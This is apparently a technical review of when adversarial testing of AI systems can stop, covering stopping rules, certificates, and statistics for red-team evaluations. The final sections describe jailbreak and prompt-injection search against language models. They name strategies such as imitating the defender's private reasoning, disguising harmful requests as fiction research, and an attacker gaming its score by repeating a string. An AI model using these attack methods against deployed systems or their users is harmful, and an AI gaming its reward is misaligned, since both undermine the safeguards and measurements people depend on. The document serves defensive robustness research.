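A developer may only want to know whether damage can exceed a tolerance. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies algorithms that must either find a policy whose value is above a threshold or declare that none exists. Its algorithm declares that none exists once the upper confidence bound on the value at the start of an episode falls below the threshold.

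Confirming that no good enough attack exists can take far more episodes than confirming that one does. Let g be the gap between the worst-case damage and the threshold. If a good enough attack exists, the part of the episode count that depends on β is at most of order H² · log(1/β) / g², regardless of the number of states and actions. If none exists, this part is at least of order HSA · log(1/β) / g² in the hardest environments. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and g = 1, making β ten times smaller takes roughly 23,000 more episodes if a good enough attack exists and at least 2.3 million more if none does, again leaving out constants.

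One can confirm an attack by replaying it until its average damage is clear, but ruling out every attack requires checking each action in each state, because any of them might lead to a damaging transition. Finding the attack to replay still takes a number of episodes that grows with S and A.

If the worst-case damage exactly equals the threshold, no algorithm with this guarantee stops after a finite number of episodes on average. A developer can avoid this by accepting an "uncertain" result when the damage is near the threshold. Li and Cheung's experiments used environments with four states and two actions. Every environment had a policy that met the threshold, so they didn't test the case where none does, which takes more episodes to establish.

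These guarantees depend heavily on freezing the defender. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner whose environment can change arbitrarily between episodes. The learner's regret is how much worse it does in total than the best fixed policy would have done. Over T episodes of K steps, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of order √((SA)^K · T), up to logarithmic factors, where S and A now count the states and actions at each step.

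This grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With two states, four actions and eight steps, the guarantee becomes meaningful only after about 1.4 billion episodes. Before that, average regret per episode may not fall much. A defender in training doesn't change in the way that would make the attacker's learning hardest, so learning against it may be much easier. But without some limit on how the defender changes, the attacker's results give no practical guarantee.

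### Bounds for neural-network defenders

A defender that reads images or sensor data may face too many states for any of these methods. Most work on certifying such defenders considers attackers that slightly alter what the defender observes, and some of it proves much smaller statements:

| Method | What it bounds | Threat model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds and convex relaxation | The network's outputs for one observation | Each input number changes by at most a set amount | Proof |
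| Randomised smoothing | The change in observation needed to alter one action of a noise-averaged policy | The whole change has limited length | Proof, with a stated confidence |
| Certified return of a smoothed policy | Total reward over an episode | Limited change at every step | Proof for the smoothed policy |
| Learned worst-case value | Total reward over an episode | Limited change to observations or actions | Estimate |

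Interval methods pass a range for each input through the network, layer by layer, and obtain a range for each output. The result covers every allowed observation but can be very loose, because the calculation doesn't account for different units depending on the same input. Suppose two units each copy an input x that lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Convex relaxation reduces this error by tracking some of the relationships between units. Ahmed, who trained robots to cross a shared grid, decided against interval bounds because they are loose for networks of the size used in that work.

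To turn the output ranges into a bound on damage, let B(s) be the set of defender actions that the ranges can't rule out in state s. If the environment is small enough, one can apply the earlier inequality as though the attacker could choose any action in B(s). This gives a valid upper bound, but looser ranges put more actions in B(s), including some that no attacker could cause. The resulting overestimate can build up over a long episode.

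Randomised smoothing replaces the defender with one that adds random noise to its observation many times and takes the most common resulting action. If this action wins a share p of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to the observation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed action. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve, so p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 give R = 0.23.

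Ahmed's attackers could change each number in a robot's observation by up to 0.2. The observation is a five-by-five window with three numbers per cell, or 75 numbers. Changing them all by 0.2 gives a perturbation of length 0.2 × √75 ≈ 1.73, over seven times the radius in the example. More noise would increase the radius but also make it harder for the robot to see where it is.

Ahmed uses the certificate only to check how smooth the policy is. It applies to the smoothed policy at sampled states, whereas the robots use the ordinary policy. It also concerns single actions, not whether the robots reach their goals. The best-defended robots still succeeded 77.5% of the time under the strongest attack setting, and the certificate doesn't show whether another attack could lower that rate further.

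*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies a lower bound on a risk-sensitive measure of the smoothed policy's total reward over an episode, for every allowed sequence of changes to the observations. A guarantee for the whole episode is much closer to what a developer needs, but certificates based on noise tend to weaken as episodes get longer.

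Under a standard bound for Gaussian noise, the guaranteed success rate can fall quickly as episodes get longer. Suppose a smoothed defender completes its task in 99% of episodes without an attacker. If the attacker can shift each observation by a length of 0.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the shifts over T steps have a combined length of 0.2σ√T, and the guaranteed success rate is Φ(2.33 − 0.2√T). This is 91% for 25 steps, 63% for 100 and 5% for 400. The defender might succeed in far more than 5% of the 400-step episodes against any real attacker, but we couldn't prove that with this bound.

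### Estimates that look like bounds

Many methods for training robust defenders produce a number called the worst-case value. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* shows how a proof can turn into an estimate. In its threat model, the attacker adds a small change to each of the defender's actions. The paper defines an update that assumes the worst allowed change at every step, and proves that repeating the update converges on the defender's exact value against the best attacker.

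In the practical version, a neural network approximates this value from sampled experience, and gradient descent searches for the worst change. Like the search for a learned attacker, gradient descent can get stuck and miss that change, which makes the defender look safer than it is. The network can also overestimate or underestimate the value. The result may be useful for training, but it isn't an upper bound on damage.

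Andam and colleagues describe a similar mixture of proof and estimate. The existing method WocaR-RL uses convex relaxation to find which actions an attacker could cause, but then trains a network to estimate their long-term consequences. Andam and colleagues avoid the extra network by reweighting episodes from ordinary training by how likely a worst-case policy would have been to produce them. These weights can become extremely small or large, so the estimates can be very noisy. The team sensibly still tested its defenders against thousands of learned attackers.

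A developer can tell a proved bound from an estimate by asking how a failed optimisation step would affect it. The failure makes a proved bound U unnecessarily high, but it may make an estimate of the damage too low.

### Why no method works efficiently for every system

Hardness results limit what any general method can do. One applies when the attacker can't observe the whole state, for instance because the defender has a private memory. The attacker's best action may then depend on everything it has seen and done. With two possible observations and four actions per step, there are about 17 million possible histories after eight steps and about 10^18 after twenty.

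Finding the best policy in such problems is PSPACE-hard, even over a limited number of steps. It is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, regardless of time. The proof turns logical puzzles into planning problems in which the attacker sets some of the variables and chance sets the others. At the start, chance secretly selects one condition to check at the end. Since the attacker doesn't know which, it can be certain of success only if its choices satisfy every condition. An efficient method for finding worst-case attackers would therefore solve all these puzzles efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

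Without a limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable in general whether some attacker does more than a given amount of damage. The attacker's beliefs about the hidden state are probabilities, which can take infinitely many values and so can act as unlimited memory. One can therefore construct a problem such that solving it would determine whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in every case. A time limit removes this obstacle. Discounting also removes it if an approximate answer is enough, because discounted damage in the distant future hardly counts.

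The other result concerns neural networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any allowed observation can push such a network's output past a threshold is NP-complete. If one knew which units were active, the network would be linear and the question would be easy. But n units whose states are unknown have up to 2^n possible combinations, and one can connect the units to represent any logical formula. Even this result covers only a single decision by the defender, not a whole episode.

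These results are about the hardest cases, so we can infer little from them about any particular defender. If interval bounds show that only 12 of a network's 10,000 units can switch between active and inactive, there are at most 4,096 combinations to check. Exact answers can also be possible when information is hidden. Software by Rudolph and colleagues computed exact best responses in under a minute in games with millions of situations. The theorems measure difficulty relative to the length of the rules, and short rules can produce an enormous number of histories. If all the histories fit in a computer's memory, the calculation may still be routine.

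A developer also can't treat the difficulty of this proof as a defence, because a devastating attack may be easy to find even when it is infeasible to prove which attack is the worst. Amateurs can carry out the cyclic attack against KataGo in Go, although nobody can compute KataGo's exact worst case. If a verification program runs out of time, the defender might be safe or unsafe.

### What a certificate leaves open

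A certificate covers only the attackers in Π. Ahmed's threat model fixes the obstacles and goals and lets the attacker alter only what the robots observe, so no certificate for it would cover an attacker that moves an obstacle. Similarly, a proof that a simulated runner tolerates small sensor errors wouldn't cover the attackers in Gleave and colleagues' work, because the runner saw them accurately and still fell.

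An upper bound of 0.01 on average damage allows a loss of 0.01 in every episode, but it also allows a total loss in one episode out of a hundred. If total losses at that rate are unacceptable, the developer needs a certificate that bounds their probability. Similarly, a proof about a simulator carries over to a real robot only if the simulator is accurate enough.

Retraining the defender changes P_δ, but the developer doesn't always have to start the proof again. If the environment has few enough states and actions to list, the developer can check in one pass whether the old V still satisfies the inequality for the new defender. If it does, the old upper bound still holds. If it doesn't, the states where the inequality fails are a good place to start the next search.

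## Estimating what the search has missed

Without a proved upper bound, a developer can still treat stopping as a statistical question: how likely is it that the search so far has missed something worse? If each independent restart finds the worst attack with probability p, then n restarts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If each restart independently has probability p of finding the attack, it takes 59 restarts to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once when p = 0.05. It takes 299 when p = 0.01 and 2,995 when p = 0.001.

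We don't know p, but we can use the same formula to find which values of p would make n failures in a row unlikely. By the rule of three, if an attack has not appeared in n independent restarts, we can be 95% confident that its chance of appearing in each restart is at most about 3/n. After 59 restarts, an unseen attack could therefore still have a 5% chance of appearing in each one. If its chance is 1%, the 59 restarts had a 55% chance of missing it.

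### Counting the attacks that keep turning up

Researchers in numerical optimisation met this problem much earlier, in a method called multistart. A program picks a random starting point, improves it until it reaches a local optimum, records that optimum, and starts again. The starting points that lead to a given optimum form its region of attraction, and the region's share of the space is the chance that one restart finds that optimum. Restarting an attacker's training with a new random seed works in much the same way.

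Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *Bayesian stopping rules for multistart global optimization methods*, treat both the number of optima and the sizes of their regions as unknown. Before the search, they regard every number of optima as equally likely and, for a given number, every way of dividing the space among them as equally likely. Suppose n restarts have found w different optima. Bayes' theorem then gives

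expected number of optima = w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)

expected share of the space covered = (n − w − 1)(n + w) / (n(n − 1)).

If 30 restarts have found five distinct attacks, the expected total number of attacks is 5 × 29 / 23 ≈ 6.3. The five known attacks cover about 96.6% of the space, so the next restart has a 3.4% chance of finding a new one. But the same analysis gives only a 35% probability that no others exist.

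The simplest of Boender and Rinnooy Kan's rules stops the search when the expected total number of attacks rounds to the number already found. If only five attacks have been found, that happens at 67 restarts. Another rule assumes that missing an attack is as bad as running c extra restarts, and continues the search while the chance that the next restart finds a new attack is above 1/c. With five attacks found, this rule stops at 56 restarts if c is 100 and at 174 if c is 1,000.

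Lagaris and Tsoulos (2007), in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization*, tried the rounding rule on 21 test functions. The search found all 527 minima of one function, but on another, with 100 minima, it stopped after finding 12 on average. It probably stopped early because of the rule's assumption about region sizes. With two optima, for example, the prior gives only about a 1 in 33,000 chance that one region is at least as small as 1/65,536 of the space. An attack that takes a precise sequence of actions has a tiny region like this, which the rule more or less assumes doesn't exist.

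For the hockey attackers described earlier, twenty restarts found two ways of scoring, so the formula gives an expected total of 2.4. The rounding rule would have stopped the search after 16 restarts if both had appeared by then. Later searches that withheld the reward for known strategies found eight more. The estimate may still have been right about what restarts could find, since a hundred more might have ended in the same two places, but it didn't measure how many weaknesses the goalie had.

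The rule also doesn't hold if the search adapts to what it has already found. The starting points can come from any distribution, but that distribution must stay the same across runs so that each optimum has a fixed chance of being found. Withholding rewards or starting from the previous attacker changes those chances from one run to the next.

### Attacks seen only once

Boender and Rinnooy Kan's estimates depend only on n and w, so they are the same whether the search found each of the five attacks six times or found one 26 times and the others once each. The second pattern is more worrying, because if the search found four attacks only once, it probably missed others like them.

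The Good-Turing estimate uses this information. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and Jack Good's work on the Enigma cipher. If f₁ is the number of attacks seen exactly once, then

chance that the next restart finds something new ≈ f₁ / n.

The reason is that any of the n restarts was equally likely to come last. Whichever came last would have found a new attack only if no other restart had found the same one, which is true of f₁ of the n restarts. The estimate is therefore 0 if every attack was found six times, and 4/30, or 13%, if four attacks were found only once.

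Software testers use the estimate in fuzzing, which exposes errors by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so researchers decided from experience. Böhme proposes treating inputs like animals caught in an ecological survey, with each kind of program behaviour as a species. An error that nobody has triggered would be a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals any new species is an upper bound on the chance that it triggers such an error. If 50 species have appeared exactly once in a million inputs, that bound is about 50 in a million.

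*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested the estimates by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found reasonably low bias. AFL is adaptive, meaning that it uses what it learns about a program to choose later inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive ones. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, so estimates that rely on earlier inputs are too low. A tester who stops when the estimate is low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

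New estimators have been proposed that allow for adaptive bias, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still describe this bias as preventing accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. A reinforcement-learning attacker changes its behaviour after every update, so the plain Good-Turing estimate is at least as unsafe for an attacker of this kind as for a fuzzer.

The estimate can also be too high, because a single input usually runs many pieces of code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the first input produces 23 species seen once, so f₁/n gives a "probability" of 23. The paper's estimator uses the fraction of inputs that contain at least one such species, so it can't exceed 1. On eight benchmark programs, its median error was a fifth of the old estimator's, and testers relying on the old one would have wasted seven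 times as much time before stopping. The theory assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, so it gives no guarantee for adaptive fuzzers, but in tests with them the new estimator was still up to ten times more accurate than the old one.

### Rare in the search, easy for an attacker

Even a perfect estimate of this kind describes only what the searcher is likely to come across. In the invented example with two routes, a random episode completes the long route with probability 1/65,536. If the attacker plays 50,000 random episodes, the chance that it never completes the long route is

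(1 − 1/65,536)^50,000 ≈ 47%.

In that case, the only results are 0 damage and 0.3 damage, each of which has occurred thousands of times. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new result is therefore 0. The rule of three gives a more cautious upper bound of 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000 episodes. The true chance is about 1.5 in 100,000, so the bound is correct, but an attacker who knows the route does 1.0 damage every time.

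The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often random play reaches the long route, but someone who knows the route has no reason to play at random. A 95% chance of finding the route would take about 196,000 random episodes. If the route had twelve actions instead of eight, it would take about 50 million, yet the route would be hardly any more difficult to follow for someone who knew it. Similarly, ordinary games rarely produce the positions that the cyclic attack on KataGo needs, but an attacker can produce them on purpose.

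Böhme's guarantee has the same scope, because it bounds the probability that the fuzzer finds a vulnerability. Someone who studies the source code may go straight to an input that the fuzzer would almost never generate.

Weighting the unseen probability by damage doesn't help much either. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of human taste, estimated the value of judging criteria that its search had not found, and added a separate allowance for a few rare criteria that might be worth far more than the rest. The equivalent allowance for attacks would have to be the greatest possible damage, because a single missed route can cause all of that damage. In the two-route example, this gives a bound of 1.0, which the developer knew before the search began.

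### How much a clean result can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states the same limitation in general terms. Finding no harm on inputs drawn from one distribution does not bound the harm under another unless a further assumption links the two. Kaur then asks how much finding no harm could show even if the test inputs were representative.

The answer is a quantity Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. It is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, given a fixed testing budget. Take the hypothesis that the system causes harm at rate p, and compare it with the hypothesis that the rate is only half as high. A clean result on n independent tests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

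[ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]^n.

For p = 0.001 and a benchmark of 520 prompts, the factor is 0.77, so even odds become 0.77 to 1. For p = 0.01 it is about 0.07, which is strong evidence. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm:

| Harm rate p | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
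|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The last column would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. The long route's chance under random play is just above that limit.

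In practice the ceiling is lower because test prompts resemble each other. If a benchmark's prompts come in groups of 25 and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

Kaur also shows that for common harms a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs. Finding none therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, and finding exactly one still favours it by about 7. This reasoning is right for estimating how often harm occurs. For someone looking for the most-damaging policy, however, one attack that works reliably matters far more than its frequency in the benchmark, and Kaur notes that a reproduced failure can show something about what the system can do that no clean result can.

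The framework also covers adaptive searches, but each whole search counts as one trial. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one trial, and so has a developer who trains an attacker for 200 million steps. To run a second trial, the developer has to start again with nothing carried over from the first.

One such trial can still be strong evidence. Let q₁ be the chance that the whole search succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed search multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, this factor is 1/9. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the factor is only 2/3. A method's attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how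 much evidence its failures provide.

To estimate q₁, the developer has to run the search against a system with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. Few developers report doing this. The Go experiments accidentally contain one, because defender 9 had a serious weakness. Both attackers trained without the earlier defenders still almost always lost to it at 4,096 visits. With two failures in two trials, q₁ could still be as high as 78%, but this record doesn't support assuming 90%.

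Kaur's result therefore still holds for an adaptive search if each complete search counts as one trial and q₁ and q₀ are known. Kaur leaves open whether a cleverly adaptive method could need far fewer trials for rare harms than the table suggests, and says that demonstrating this would move the boundary.

### Audits that can stop at any moment

Ordinary significance tests are unreliable if the tester chooses cases and stopping times after seeing results. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by treating an audit as a series of bets. They test the hypothesis that the system is robust, meaning that it scores at least q on every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of its inputs. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a subgroup, draws a case from it and bets that the system will score below q.

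Suppose q is 90% and the auditor bets on a pass rate of 60%. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. If the system really passes 90% of cases, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If every subgroup has a pass rate of at least 90%, this holds however the auditor chooses the next case. Ville's inequality then implies that a stake starting at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A failure, a pass and two more failures would take it to about 43, so the auditor could stop after those four cases and report a weakness.

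This guarantee holds in full even when the search is adaptive. In experiments with a planted weakness in chemistry questions, an auditor that knew where to look could reach a verdict in as few as 15 to 25 cases. An adaptive auditor that had to find the weakness needed more cases, but did much better than auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance, which often passed the faulty system.

Zhou and colleagues pass a system when they can reject a second hypothesis, that by case number m the auditor will have settled on a subgroup where the system scores below q. They prove that before case m no valid procedure can pass a good system more often than it is allowed to pass a bad one by mistake. An auditor can therefore stop at any point to report a weakness, but has to test all m cases, with m chosen in advance, before reporting that there isn't one.

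Even then, a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't work. It certifies the system as robust only if the auditor would eventually find any failing subgroup, and only as the budget grows without limit. The result also depends on the minimum subgroup size, ε, which Zhou and colleagues set at 5%. The long route can make up at most 0.03% of a subgroup containing 5% of random episodes. If only 1.0 damage counts as a failure, the defender would meet a 99% standard on every subgroup even with the long route completely open.

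### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

Sometimes the developer already has an attack that works occasionally and wants to know how often it would succeed if someone repeated it many times. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N can greatly overestimate this if p is an average over different requests. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts success on practically every request within 1,000 attempts, but the attack would succeed on only 50% of them.

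Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences in a method called SABER. They assume that the success probabilities of the different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. They fit the parameters to the number of successes in n attempts at each request. The predicted share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds is then

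ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^a,

where a is the parameter that describes how many requests have success probabilities close to 0. The smaller a is, the more of these stubborn requests there are and the more slowly the success rate rises. If an attack has succeeded on 70% of requests within 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the formula predicts 85% within 1,000.

With 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline, according to the paper's abstract. The introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25. The researchers also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text started with a lower success rate than a more sophisticated one but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

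SABER doesn't work for an adaptive search, because it assumes that every attempt at a request has the same, independent chance of success and that the attacker, defender and judge stay fixed. An attacker that learns from its failures would succeed sooner than predicted. Under SABER's beta distribution, the predicted success rate also approaches 100% as N grows, so the method can't identify requests on which the attack never works. It is a good way to avoid underestimating a known attack, but it gives no information about other attacks.

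### Discovery over many rounds

The methods so far concern a defender that stays the same. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when repeated discovery and repair will eventually remove every attack. They make three assumptions about a finite set of M possible attacks:

- In every round, each attack that still works has at least a chance ε of being discovered, whatever has happened before.
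- The defender repairs every discovered attack by the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

A given attack then remains undiscovered after t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance that any attack remains is at most M(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 0.01, about 990 rounds give 95% confidence that none is left. The Go experiments ran nine rounds. For the bound to give the same confidence with just ten attacks in nine rounds, each attack must have a 45% chance of discovery in every round.

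This result allows the search to adapt. The rounds don't have to be independent, and the search can favour some attacks over others, as long as every working attack's chance of being discovered stays at or above ε. But that condition is very demanding. Majumdar and Chavan point out that evidence that the attacks are varied doesn't show that the condition holds, and a developer can't measure the chance of discovering an attack that nobody knows about.

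The chance of discovery can shrink over time without ruining the result, provided it shrinks slowly enough. If the chance in round t is ε_t, the same argument shows that an attack survives with probability at most

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) ⋯ (1 − ε_t).

The probability that an attack goes unfound tends to 0 if the chances of finding it in each round add up to infinity. For example, if the chance in round t is 1/t from the second round on, the attack goes unfound for T rounds with probability 1/T. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite, and the attack has a 50% chance of never being found. An attacker that narrows its search as it succeeds, like the language-model attackers in Tava's experiments, could easily have chances with a finite sum. Each new round would then add less than the one before to the chance of finding a different kind of attack.

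The other two assumptions also often fail. In plain alternation, the defender loses old repairs. In Go, the defenders kept their repairs, but repairing one form of the cyclic attack left many others working. Majumdar and Chavan extend their model to repairs that cover whole families of attacks, so fewer separate discoveries are needed.

They also consider sets of attacks that keep growing, for instance because a language model accepts ever longer conversations. If each attack has some fixed chance of being discovered in every round after it becomes possible, the defender eventually repairs each one. But some attack may still be unrepaired in every round, so the developer may never reach a round after which it is safe to stop.

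The paper's title refers to a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. Here the defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses before an attack and on repairing them afterwards, then the attacker decides how hard to search. In the paper's numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten the time a system stayed compromised without making a compromise less likely. Faster repair would therefore come too late for a developer worried about an attack that does all its damage in one episode.

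## How developers of language models end the search

An attacker of a language model can write almost any text, or edit a document that the defender will read, whereas a Go player can make only legal moves. A judge then scores the defender's response. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce something it has been trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for somebody else, so that it leaks data or does something its user never asked for.

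### Attacks made of text

Developers of language models cannot list every possible attack, let alone compute the worst one by working backwards. GCG, a well-known automatic attack, searches for a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to add to a request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 such strings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes GCG as taking 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all. Other attacks fill a page, span several messages or use images.

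Small changes in wording can also greatly change a model's behaviour, so an attack that almost works is little help in choosing what to try next. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks are unreliable for this reason, and they recommend methods that propose and revise whole passages of text.

The developer also has to define the threat model, including which text the attacker can edit and how often it can query the defender. The attacker can also produce false successes. In one run by Nasr and colleagues, it learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, without revealing any real weakness. They checked their reported attacks by hand.

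### GPT-Red

The largest published search of this kind is OpenAI's, from July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker and a varied group of defenders at the same time. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker (such as leaking private data) and a place where the attacker can insert text, such as one search result.
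2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
3. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the threat model, which earn nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task, now with the final attack inserted. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
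5. Both models learn from the result.

Each episode therefore contains a small search of its own. In a test with an attacker that was not being trained, revising one attack over many queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues report this budget but no convergence test, and they don't explain why training ended when it did.

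Smaller experiments show how hard it would be to pick a stopping point from the training curve. When one attacker trained with one defender, the attack success rate dipped each time the defender learned to block the current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. A developer who stopped during a dip would have seen a low success rate just before a new attack appeared. The stronger and more complex strategies also tended to emerge late. One of them, which worked against a wide range of models, imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's text for its own thoughts.

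The researchers checked for the cycling that plain alternation can cause. They tested attackers saved at different points in training against defenders saved at different points, and later attackers were almost always better against every defender. This is good evidence that the attacker was improving, but it can't show how much more it could have improved.

In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, much as Tava measured in smaller models. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped, because no single attack beat them all. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one defender often failed against others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

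### GPT-Red and human testers

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. They replaced the human competitors' attacks with new ones written by AI attackers, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red did best by a wide margin. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could query the defender.

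This result covers only scenarios the organisers had already set up. The researchers note that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. A developer who replaced human testers with GPT-Red would search the known scenarios more thoroughly but might miss a threat that nobody had written a scenario for.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios, and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They performed similarly on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red succeeded in harder ones. Anyone testing the agent with GPT-5.5 alone could have mistaken its plateau for the limit of what was possible and stopped searching.

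### The evaluation of GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company had been doing the same with weaker attackers since GPT-5.2, so this was one round of a longer outer loop. The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red writes new attacks in a copy of the 2025 competition | Under 4% succeed |
| Replay of the human attacks from that competition | None succeed, after correcting one grading error |
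| Strong GPT-Red attacks, datasets and a whole field of work (agentic coding) kept out of training | The model resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning | The model resists 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

If OpenAI had set a target of 4%, GPT-5.6 would have passed the first test and failed the third by a wide margin. Some of the failures may not be real. Wallace and colleagues say that label errors, reward errors and ambiguous cases sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%. A developer who wants a target near zero therefore first has to find out how often the judge is wrong.

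The 4% figure is also an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would need only 17 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. But the test left out the additional protections around OpenAI's deployed products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

A more serious problem is that the first test used the attacker whose attacks had trained the defender. GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 within an episode, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner also beat its old attacker, then lost to a new one trained against it. The equivalent test would be to continue training GPT-Red against a frozen GPT-5.6 and see whether its attacks still succeed less than 4% of the time.

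Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. They expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which will help train the next model.

### A plateau rule at Microsoft

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) state a rule for choosing the final defender, unlike the GPT-Red team. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains an attacker and a defender in turn, switching every ten steps for up to 500 steps. They keep the defender from the point where the attack reward levels off. They argue that neither side improves after that, and that more training only risks overfitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

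The method is based on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the training against financial-services filters described earlier, it scores each attack against others written for the same goal:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the defender refuses all eight attacks in a group, every attack's advantage is 0, and the attack reward gives the attacker no signal for how to improve. A plateau can therefore persist even if a different attack would work.

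The attacker had narrowed its approach, presenting nearly every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The researchers tried two ways to keep its word choice more random. One produced slightly more varied attacks but lowered their success rate from 84% to 73%, and the other made almost no difference. Neither changed the underlying strategies much, because the reward still favoured whatever framing already worked.

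The finished defender shows what this plateau was worth. These are the attack success rates on four public sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, before and after training against the larger of two attackers:

| Test set | Before training | After AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 39.3% | 24.0% |

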